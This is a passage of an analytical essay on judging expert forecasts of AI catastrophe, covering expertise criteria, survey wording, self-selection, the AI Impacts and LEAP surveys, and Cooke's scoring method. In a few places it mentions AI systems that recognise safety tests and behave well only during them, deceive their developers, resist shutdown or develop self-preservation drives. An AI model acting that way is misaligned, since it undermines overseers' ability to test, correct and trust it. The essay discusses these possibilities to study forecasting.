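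Another reader of the essay raised a problem that neither side has solved. Before adopting a precaution, a government needs to know how much the precaution would reduce the risk, which requires an estimate of the risk without it. Scientists can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact assuming nobody tries to prevent it, and can project the climate assuming nobody makes a special effort to cut emissions. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable in order to sell them. An expert who puts the risk at 1% may think AI is harmless, or may think it is extremely dangerous but expect people to take strong precautions. In the second case, an official would be wrong to skip the precautions because of the 1% estimate, even if the estimate was sound.

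## Who counts as an expert on AI risk

Surveys on AI risk have defined experts in different ways. According to Gizmodo, the AI Impacts survey questioned 2,778 scientists who had published peer-reviewed AI studies, and its researchers argued that familiarity with the technology puts such people in a good position to make "educated guesses" about its future. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) drew its 272 experts from industry, academia, government and the community. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes asking more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. The centre valued their answers as evidence of how people close to the technology see its risks, not as predictions.

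Organisers can easily check who has published a paper or works at an AI company, but checking who tends to be right is much harder.

### Expertise and reputation

Rae and Alexander distinguish two meanings of "expert": someone whose judgement gets extra weight because of their qualifications and experience, and someone who makes especially accurate forecasts. People who rely on credentials assume that experts in the first sense are also experts in the second.

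In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a subject and the skill to use them to answer new questions correctly. A reputational expert is someone widely believed to be an expert, whether or not they are one. Knowing more than most people isn't enough to make someone an expert. *What do experts know* gives the example of an undergraduate who has taken one chemistry course.

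An accurate forecaster repeatedly gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, similarly hold that expertise leads to superior performance that a person can reproduce.

Goldman also allows a weaker sense of "expert", meaning someone who knows the evidence and what prominent researchers have said about it but may be wrong about the main question. Many people are experts on AI risk in this sense. They can explain the arguments for and against expecting a catastrophe and say who made them. A listener who wants a probability needs an expert in the stronger sense, and a professorship does not show that someone is one.

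### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, without first becoming an expert. AI risk is a hard case. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Hinton estimates the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 10–20%, while *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) cites LeCun as believing it is effectively zero. Goldman suggests five kinds of evidence that could help a novice decide.

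**Arguments.** Goldman calls a statement exoteric if a novice can check it and esoteric otherwise. Experts' arguments usually contain many esoteric premises, so a novice can seldom judge the conclusion directly. But the novice may notice that one expert rebuts every point while the other leaves objections unanswered. This is some sign of greater expertise, though an unreliable one, because skilled debaters can look well informed when they are not. Arguments about AI risk have unusually many exoteric premises. A layperson can't tell whether a training method will produce a system with hidden goals, but may judge as well as an engineer whether a company would switch off a profitable product because of a suspicion.

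**Agreement among experts.** Goldman warns against judging a view merely by how many experts hold it. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. A second expert's agreement is further evidence only if that expert would have been less likely to agree had the first been wrong. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The signatures show that the worry is common inside the companies. But the employees endorsed a shared text, and some probably signed because colleagues had, so the statement is much weaker evidence than 1,386 separate assessments would be.

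**Appraisals by other experts** include degrees, prizes and jobs. Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, since established experts award them to people who have mastered the field's accepted facts and methods. A doctorate in machine learning shows that examiners found the candidate competent at machine learning. No institution awards a comparable qualification for predicting what AI will do to society, and Hinton and LeCun both hold the Turing Award, so their credentials don't help a novice choose between their views.

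**Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Novices can often find out who pays an expert, but they have more difficulty detecting a bias that runs through a whole field. If researchers habitually exaggerate their findings to attract funding, for example, every expert the novice consults for a second opinion may have the same bias.

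Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence of who is an expert. In 2000, a novice could not work out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Novices can therefore recognise an astronomer's skill without understanding astronomy. If that astronomer trains students or vouches for colleagues, novices have some reason to trust them too. No one has such a track record on AI catastrophe, so there is no proven expert to vouch for the others.

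Using these criteria takes some expertise. A novice may not be able to tell whether a researcher's reply answered an objection or changed the subject, and may not know that experts at different universities learned their views from the same few people. The criteria are most useful for ruling out people who have an obvious financial motive, ignore objections or have repeatedly failed at similar forecasts. They are much less useful for showing that any of the remaining people can put a reliable number on the risk.

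### Kahneman and Klein's two conditions

When an expert has no track record, a listener can still ask whether the expert has had a chance to learn the skill. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgement is often flawed, while Gary Klein studied professionals whose intuitions were impressively good. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise*, they agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must be regular enough that certain signs reliably go with particular outcomes, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those signs.

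Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They had seen many sick babies and soon found out which ones had infections. They could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not say how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the cues, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. Helmer thought experts in inexact fields have this kind of unwritten knowledge. But Kahneman and Klein trust long-term political forecasters less than they trust the nurses, because they think large-scale historical developments are too complex for anyone to learn to predict.

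Building AI systems is closer to the nurses' situation than forecasting a catastrophe is. An engineer who changes a training method can often see the effect within hours or days and try again. So if an experienced engineer feels that a training run is going wrong, others should take that feeling seriously. But feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid and checked them by feeling the patients' tongues. He did not wash his hands between patients, so he was spreading the disease he predicted. AI developers could also wrongly conclude that a model is safe if it recognises safety tests and behaves well only during them.

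Forecasting AI progress partly meets the conditions. Some measures of capability have followed steady trends, and forecasters can learn within months whether a new model has reached a given test score. But a new training method can break a trend, and someone who forecasts ten years ahead will see the results of only a few such forecasts in a career. Forecasters' intuitions about next year's models therefore deserve more trust than their intuitions about the 2040s.

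Predicting a catastrophe meets neither condition. There are no past cases, so nobody has had the chance to learn the warning signs. Smaller incidents provide some practice, but observers can't tell which ones would have led to disaster if people had responded differently.

The same person can therefore be skilled at one of these tasks and unskilled at another. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the norm among professionals. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking a company's accounts but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Professionals struggle to see where their skill ends, and confidence is a poor guide because it often reflects the consistency of the information rather than its quality. An AI researcher may sound as sure about the fate of humanity as about a training run, but listeners should not give the two judgements equal weight.

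In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi argues that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices. The nurses are a counterexample, as are the livestock judges, test pilots and insurance analysts who showed genuine expertise in a review cited by Kahneman and Klein. The same review found poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts. Forecasters of AI catastrophe are more like the intelligence analysts, who also have to predict the behaviour of secretive organisations from incomplete information, and often learn late or never whether they were right.

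Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition. Experts can also reach a forecast through explicit reasoning, which other people can check step by step even if the expert has had little practice. When experts estimate the probability of catastrophe, their stated reasons should therefore carry more weight than their intuition.

### Five groups of candidates

A panel on AI risk can include at least five kinds of people. One is superforecasters, generalists selected for high accuracy on earlier short-term questions. The others know a subject, but their forecasts may never have been scored.

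| Group | Knows most about | Often lacks | Interests and pressures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | How AI systems learn and fail | Knowledge of politics and institutions, and of the literature on AI catastrophe | Their careers benefit if people think AI is powerful, but suffer if people think it is too dangerous to build |
| AI safety specialists | Arguments and experiments about loss of control | Practice at forecasting, and sometimes engineering experience | Their jobs and grants depend on others taking the risk seriously |
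| AI company staff | Unreleased models and company plans | Freedom to share what they know | Strict regulation could reduce their pay and the value of their shares, while talk of immense power may attract investors |
| Superforecasters | Turning evidence into probabilities | Technical depth and inside information | Their reputation depends on short-term accuracy, which usually rewards expecting little change |
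| Scholars of other disasters | How accidents, wars and pandemics unfold, and how people survive them | Knowledge of AI | They may see AI as another case of the disaster they study, or as a rival for funding |

Nobody in the table has all the knowledge needed to forecast a catastrophe. A historian of nuclear accidents may be better than a machine-learning researcher at judging whether governments would notice a danger in time, but have no expertise on whether a future system could deceive its developers. An organiser could ask each group about the steps it understands and combine the answers, although someone would still have to judge how the steps fit together.

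Company staff have the strongest interests, and theirs are the hardest to interpret. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. This could cost their employers money, which makes the request more credible, but the statement also describes intense competitive pressure on each company not to slow down alone. An employee could want a slowdown that binds every company because they think AI is dangerous, or because the slowdown would stop competitors from catching up.

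Individual employees have gone further than the statement. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high". According to Common Dreams, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that many colleagues in the industry privately fear that superhuman systems could "kill us all by the end of the decade". If Coxon is right, AI company staff are more worried than their public statements suggest. But Coxon was describing other people's private beliefs while leaving in protest, and may have heard mostly from colleagues who agreed. An anonymous survey of a random sample of staff would give better evidence of what they believe.

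Past statements and friendships can bias an expert, as money can. Someone who has spent ten years warning about AI, or mocking those warnings, would find it embarrassing to conclude that they had been wrong. Researchers also tend to have friends who share their views. These pressures affect skeptics of AI risk as much as believers, so a listener cannot correct for them just by lowering every estimate.

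### Self-selection

People may enter a field because they already hold the belief that a survey later measures, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect of AI researchers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 computer science students believe that AI will probably cause a catastrophe. If 30 of those 100 go into AI safety, and 9 of the other 900 do, then 30 of the 39 newcomers (77%) hold the belief before doing any research. A survey would show that most safety specialists expect a catastrophe. If the students' original opinions had nothing to do with how dangerous AI is, the survey's likelihood ratio would be 1, however large the majority.

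Self-selection does not show that the specialists are wrong. Some of the 100 students may have formed their belief by weighing good evidence, and the newcomers will learn things on the job that outsiders don't know. How their views change after they join is more informative than their initial majority. If half of the 30 worried newcomers stopped expecting a catastrophe after five years of research, or most of the 9 others began to, that would be some evidence of what the research shows. Even then, a survey of people still in the field would miss those who changed their minds and left.

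The same process can make other groups look less worried. People who think advanced AI is too dangerous to build have a reason to avoid the companies building it, or to resign from them as Coxon did. Some join anyway, hoping to make it safer, so the overall effect could be to make company staff look either more or less worried.

Selection was especially strong in a February 2026 survey of attendees at the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and the study of existential risk. The organisers asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, and 59 people agreed to let them publish their answers. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

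The lowest answer at the summit was 5%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less. The summit's question also counted disempowerment and did not name AI as the cause, so its answers should be higher. One summit respondent, for example, put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. The guest list also mattered, because someone who thinks the risk is one in a thousand is unlikely to become a leader of the movement to reduce it.

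The organisers cautioned that the sample probably leaned towards people who already thought these risks deserve dedicated attention. Critics thought the selection was narrower than that. One guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another noted that researchers who worry about AI's present harms but do not expect human-level AI soon would be unlikely to attend such a summit, and that their absence would make the group's forecasts of AI progress too uniform. The survey is therefore good evidence of what this community's leaders believe, but weak evidence of what well-informed people would conclude if they had not started out worried.

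### Field's survey of why experts disagree

Field wanted to know why experts disagree, and in particular whether sceptics know the arguments they reject. Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Field also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship where the study took place. In total, 111 people responded, or about 10%.

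When the response rate is this low, small differences in willingness to answer can distort the results. Suppose 30% of the 1,090 people were worried about AI catastrophe, and 17% of the worried people replied but only 7% of the others. The survey would then have about 56 worried respondents and 53 others, so a worried minority would look like a narrow majority. Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

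Respondents rated their familiarity with four concepts from the AI safety literature.

| Concept | Meaning | Knew it well or fairly well | Had never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | How to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than people | 23% | 58% |
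| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The idea that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 8% | 77% |

The abstract of Field's paper states that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, which overstates their ignorance. The 21% are those who knew it well or fairly well, and another 16% or so knew a little about it. Respondents could also accept the idea without knowing the term. 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI systems, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Many respondents didn't know established machine learning terms either. For example, 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a type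 of statistical model.

People who knew the safety concepts were more worried on average. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. But most of the correlations between familiarity and opinion were weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

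Field found that answers clustered into two outlooks. Respondents who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can turn them off and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Others saw AI as an agent that might escape control. Safety researchers leaned strongly towards the second view, but they made up only 9% of the sample, and the averages Field reports for them fit a group of seven people. The outlooks did not divide people on every question, as 77% of the whole sample agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought those risks were generally overstated.

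Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with its premises. But sceptics could also be less familiar with the research because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. A correlation between familiarity and concern therefore doesn't show that further reading would change sceptics' minds.

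An experiment within the survey partly tested Field's explanation. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three warned about AI or other powerful technologies, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention existential risk. Respondents rated the same nine statements before and after reading. They became slightly more worried on some measures, but the changes were too small and uncertain for Field to conclude that the passages had an effect. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. A few minutes' reading is also a weak test of what someone would believe after studying the subject properly.

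Whatever its cause, this unfamiliarity with the arguments limits what a survey of machine-learning researchers can show. A researcher who puts the risk near zero without having considered why an AI system might resist shutdown has not weighed and rejected that argument. Specialists who have read little except warnings have the same problem, because they have not weighed the case against those warnings. Both groups' answers would be better evidence if the organiser first gave them the best arguments on each side.

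## How the wording of a question changes the answer

Even a well-informed expert's answer is evidence only about the question as the expert understood it. If an organiser asks for "the risk from AI", each expert has to decide what that means, and the organiser may end up averaging answers to several different questions.

A clear question about AI catastrophe has to specify the event, the threshold of harm, the date, the part AI has to play and any condition the expert is to assume. The event could be extinction, a large number of deaths or a permanent loss of control. AI's part needs to be stated because some experts will count a terrorist who got advice from a chatbot, while others will count only systems acting on their own. A condition might be that someone builds AI that outperforms people. Hubinger's post gave an event and a deadline but no condition, and Maxwell changed the claim by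 adding "without proper safeguards".

PPC Land, a marketing news site, quotes a panelist in a Delphi study who called one of the study's questions "severely flawed" because substantial harm had already happened. The panelist reasoned that if just 200 graphic designers had each lost a year's work worth $50,000 to AI, the damage was already over $1 million, even if society gained overall. Another panelist with the same beliefs about AI could give a much lower answer by subtracting the gains.

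### The AI Impacts survey

The 2023 AI Impacts survey is old by the standards of AI, but it is still the best source on wording because its organisers asked similar questions in several ways. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, who report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected about 21,800 names of people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. They found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people responded (15%). The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting people with strong views on risk. A pilot had shown that more people took part if they were paid, so the organisers offered everyone $50.

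Most respondents saw only some of the questions, chosen at random. Two randomly chosen groups should hold similar opinions on average, so a large gap between their answers must come from the questions.

When two separate surveys get different answers, the wording may be only one of several causes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on an audience at Harvard that answered an adapted version of one AI Impacts question. The audience's median fell in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% for the AI researchers who answered the original. But the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges instead of a blank box. The audience had also chosen to attend, and they answered after more than two years of further AI progress. Nobody can say how much of the difference came from the wording.

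The AI Impacts respondents gave a probability for an extremely bad outcome in two places. They all divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, under the instruction to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist one day. Each respondent also received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

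| What respondents estimated | Number of answers | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome (e.g. human extinction), assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |

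In the last row, the median probability of extinction from losing control of AI is twice the median for extinction from AI advances of any kind. This looks like a mistake in reasoning, because the second risk includes the first. But the gap is smaller than the medians suggest. People tend to give round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half the group answers 10% or more. The share who gave such answers rose only from 47% to 51%, which could easily be chance in groups of this size.

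The answers that barely moved are harder to interpret. Grace and colleagues found them mostly consistent across the wordings. Consistency is reassuring when two questions mean the same thing, but a 100-year deadline changes the meaning. Respondents may think that nearly all the danger falls within the century, which would justify similar answers. Or they may have a general level of worry that they express as "about 5%" whatever the details. The deadline did lower the share answering 10% or more by six percentage points, so at least some respondents seem to have taken it into account.

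### Tasks and occupations

Wording had the largest effect on a question about timing. One group estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another estimated when they would be able to do the same for every occupation. Both groups were told to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt.

An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they should also be able to do every occupation. Yet the combined forecasts in the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2047 and of full automation of occupations by 2116. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than sixty years. By comparison, the forecast for tasks moved by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. Quoting only the task date or only the occupation date leaves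 out most of the uncertainty.

Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a specific job that is hard to automate may make full automation seem further away. Some people may also have imagined machines actually replacing workers, even though they were told to consider feasibility.

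The organisers also varied the format of the answers. Half the respondents named the number of years until a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within set periods, such as 10 or 20 years. For the automation of all tasks, the respondents who named years put the 50% point at 17 years, while those who gave probabilities put it at 34. Both formats should describe the same belief, so many respondents seem to have had no settled belief and to have worked one out as they answered.

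A later reanalysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pools the answers of experts asked about tasks with those of experts asked about occupations. The median expert then gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Pooling is a fair way to show how wide the uncertainty is, but it can't show which group was closer to the truth. A pooled date is more accurate than both groups' dates only if the truth lies between them.

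### Objections to the survey and AI Impacts' replies

Many people had objected to the survey's response rate. Katja Grace, who has led the survey since 2016, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that 15% is typical or high for such a large survey, and that an earlier analysis suggested a rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

Critics also suspected that people worried about AI were keener to take part. Grace's best evidence against this is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had the same median, 5%, as everyone else. Only about 10% described the subject as a particular interest. Dropouts can't explain the result either, because 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Even if everyone who dropped out had been among the least worried, the median would still have been 5%.

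Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia also took part less and gave higher estimates of the risk. Grace thinks the remaining bias is small. That is plausible for the median, although nobody knows what the 85% who didn't respond would have answered.

People who write "5%" may not mean it, and this objection is harder to answer than those about who responded. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, researchers also surveyed college graduates. Some of them saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before estimating extinction risk in the form "1 in X". Their answers were lower by a factor of nearly a million. A reduction that large would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

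Grace answers that somebody who really believed in a tiny probability would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they all meant something minuscule. Researchers have also seen the effect only once. The most persuasive point is that people who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, since they are more likely to have compared it with other unlikely events. But the rounding argument assumes that respondents have a number in mind before they answer, and the format may affect how they come up with one. All three of AI Impacts' extinction questions asked for a probability in the usual way, so their agreement doesn't show whether the format matters. Giving a random half of the AI researchers the "1 in X" version would show this.

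AI Impacts also acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to extinction. The question covers both extinction and permanent disempowerment, so someone who puts extinction at 1% and permanent disempowerment at 9% should answer 10%. Reporting that answer as a 10% chance of extinction would overstate the person's estimate tenfold. Some respondents wrote in other dangers, which suggests that many were thinking of something other than extinction.

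Grace does not think the forecasts are reliable, but defends the survey partly because it disproves what people used to claim, that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. That conclusion doesn't depend much on the wording, because with every version of the question, more than a third of respondents answered 10% or more. But it is a conclusion about researchers' opinions, and inferring the size of the risk from those opinions requires a further argument.

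AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025 Grace wrote in the FAQ that the results were "coming soon", and AI Impacts lists no later post on its blog.

### Predicting a vote instead of an event

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to collect forecasts that could later be checked. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, made up of highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. They answer a new set of questions every month, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. In the first three rounds, the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation. For many quantities they give low, middle and high estimates, so readers can see how unsure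 each expert is and how much the experts disagree.

The institute took more care than most survey organisers but still misreported one of its most quotable results. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. Experts predicted, on average, that 23% of LEAP panelists would choose the rapid scenario in 2030 as the closest match to the world. The report released on 10 November 2025 described this as the average expert seeing a 23% chance that the world would most closely match that scenario.

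The two numbers can be very different. Suppose a panelist called Ana thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it. If it doesn't, she expects 15% to choose "rapid" anyway, because they are easily impressed or read the description loosely. The share she should predict is the average of these, weighted by how likely each is:

0.20 × 90% + 0.80 × 15% = 18% + 12% = 30%

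Ben thinks rapid progress has a 40% chance, but has less faith in the panel. He expects 60% to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't:

0.40 × 60% + 0.60 × 10% = 24% + 6% = 30%

Ana and Ben both answer 30%, although Ben thinks rapid progress is twice as likely as Ana does. A reader who sees only that answer can't work out what either of them believes without knowing how each expects the panel to vote. An average answer of 23% would mean that the experts gave rapid progress about an 11% chance if they all shared Ana's view of the panel, but a 26% chance if they all shared Ben's.

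The best answer also depends on how the question is scored. LEAP scored this one by squared error, which rewards predicting the average share, so Ana should say 30%. If the institute had used absolute error, she should have said 15%, because she thinks there is an 80% chance that the share will be exactly 15%. Few people would work this out during a long survey, especially after reading several pages of scenarios.

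Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, criticised the question four days after the report came out. Bouchard first objected that even the slow scenario included a good deal of progress, such as robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes, and that calling it "slow" might lead people to treat it as the least that could happen. The confusion between shares and probabilities came up in the discussion that followed. The institute accepted the point and changed the text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

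A month after the correction, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) still wrote in a summary that the average expert saw "only a 23% chance" of rapid progress.

A correction could not repair the answers either. At least one superforecaster had taken the question to be about the probability of the scenario, and others probably did the same, so the 23% likely mixes answers to different readings of the question. The public expected slower progress than the experts on most questions, but here its average for the rapid scenario was higher, at 26%. Murphy and colleagues noticed this exception. It may be because members of the public were guessing how a panel of AI experts would vote, and thought that AI experts would be easily impressed.

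The institute asked about votes because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, and nobody can score the forecasts without an agreed outcome. But it could have asked for the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, and the answer would have been both scorable and easy to interpret. Ana expects "rapid" to win if progress is rapid and to lose if it isn't, so she would answer 20%, the probability she gives to rapid progress.

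In spring 2026, LEAP asked its panelists for the probability that more than half of them would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The organisers defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms nearly all professionals at most non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert put the probability at 80%. Experts then estimated when this majority would agree, assuming that it would, and their median answer was 2050.

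The assumption is easy to leave out when repeating the answers. An expert who gives those two answers puts the chance of agreement by 2050 at 40% (0.80 × 0.50), not 50%, because they also see a 20% chance that it won't happen this century.

### Wave 9 of LEAP

LEAP's ninth survey wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and asked about catastrophe directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death within five years of more than 10% of the people alive at the start, which is over 800 million people at today's population. Panelists estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by three dates, first assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and then assuming rapid progress. AI is a capable assistant to human workers in the slow scenario, and matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work in the rapid one.

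| Median expert's chance of an AI-related catastrophe | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The panelists also considered a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

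The same experts put the chance of an AI event that kills at least 50 people at 62%, and the chance of a catastrophe, which would kill at least 800 million under LEAP's definition, at 2%. A headline could call either number the chance of an AI disaster, but the two don't conflict because they refer to events of very different sizes.

Wave 9 defines the event, threshold, date and condition much more precisely than the AI Impacts survey did, but it leaves AI's causal role open to interpretation. Experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and the median was 15% assuming rapid progress. Some argued in their written reasons that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others considered wars and pandemics largely separate dangers. If a state used AI to plan a war that killed a billion people, the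 first group would probably count it as AI-related, but the second might not.

Precise wording can also exclude events that many readers would count. Experts in Wave 9 forecast when the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count the order because the models had already been released. That decision follows from the wording, but the forecast covers only one kind of intervention, which limits its use for judging whether governments will intervene at all.

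### Conditional forecasts and causes

Organisers ask conditional questions because experts who agree about the danger of a technology may disagree about whether it will exist. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used them in a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute (METR, 2025). In the study, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted the pace of AI progress and its effects on society under several hypothetical conditions. A conditional question lets an expert who thinks rapid progress is unlikely still tell a government how worried to be if it happens.

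An overall probability is the sum of the conditional forecasts, each multiplied by the probability of its scenario. The table above leaves out moderate progress, and the 23% from LEAP's first report can't serve as the weight for rapid progress because it is not a probability. If an expert gives 2% for slow progress, 10% for rapid progress and something in between for moderate progress, their overall estimate must be between 2% and 10%, but these answers aren't enough to determine where.

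The forecasts don't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk from 10% to 2%. When experts assume that progress is rapid, they also change their other assumptions about that world. Rapid progress might mean, for instance, that companies and countries were racing each other, and the race could be dangerous for reasons unrelated to speed.

Suppose an expert thinks there is a 50% chance of such a race. Progress is 90% likely to be rapid with a race and 10% likely without one, and otherwise it is slow. The chance of catastrophe is 11% with a race, because rivals hide accidents and put AI in charge of weapons, and 1% without one. Speed itself makes no difference. If this expert learns that progress is rapid, the probability of a race rises to 90%, and if it is slow, the probability falls to 10%:

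- If progress is rapid: 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 1% = 10%
- If progress is slow: 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%

These figures exactly match the median expert's for 2100. But if a government slowed progress without ending the race, the chance of catastrophe in this example would not change. Before anyone knew whether there was a race, it would be 6% whether progress was fast or slow.

The bias can also run in the opposite direction. If companies move quickly only when their systems are easy to control, rapid progress would be a sign of safer technology, and the difference between the two forecasts could understate the harm that speed causes.

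There is some reason to think the panelists had causes in mind, because optimists and pessimists alike wrote that faster progress raises the risk by leaving governments and society less time to adapt. The institute claims only that the scenarios allow it to "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress, which is more careful than saying that speed multiplies the risk by five. Nobody asked the panelists how much of the difference they would attribute to speed, so that share is unknown.

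A question about cause would have to specify why progress was slow. Researchers might hit a technical obstacle, investors might run out of money, or governments might agree on limits, and each of these could lead to a different level of risk. An organiser who wants to know what a treaty would achieve should describe the treaty and ask experts to compare two worlds that are alike until it is signed in one of them.

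## What experts' past accuracy shows

Organisers cannot usefully score experts on AI catastrophe itself, but they can score the same people on other questions. Roger Cooke built his scoring method, the classical model, on this idea. Experts first answer seed questions, whose answers the organisers can check. The analyst scores the experts on these and gives the better scorers more weight on the target question, the one the organisers need answered. Volcanologists have long used the method on Montserrat, and the World Health Organization has used it to estimate how much disease comes from food.

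### Cooke's classical model

For each seed question, an expert gives three numbers, chosen so that the expert sees a 5% chance that the true value is below the lowest, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the highest. These divide the possible answers into four ranges with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If the expert is calibrated, the true values will fall into the four ranges in roughly those proportions.

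Let *N* be the number of seed questions, *p*ᵢ the probability of range *i*, and *s*ᵢ the share of true values that fell in it. The mismatch between the two is

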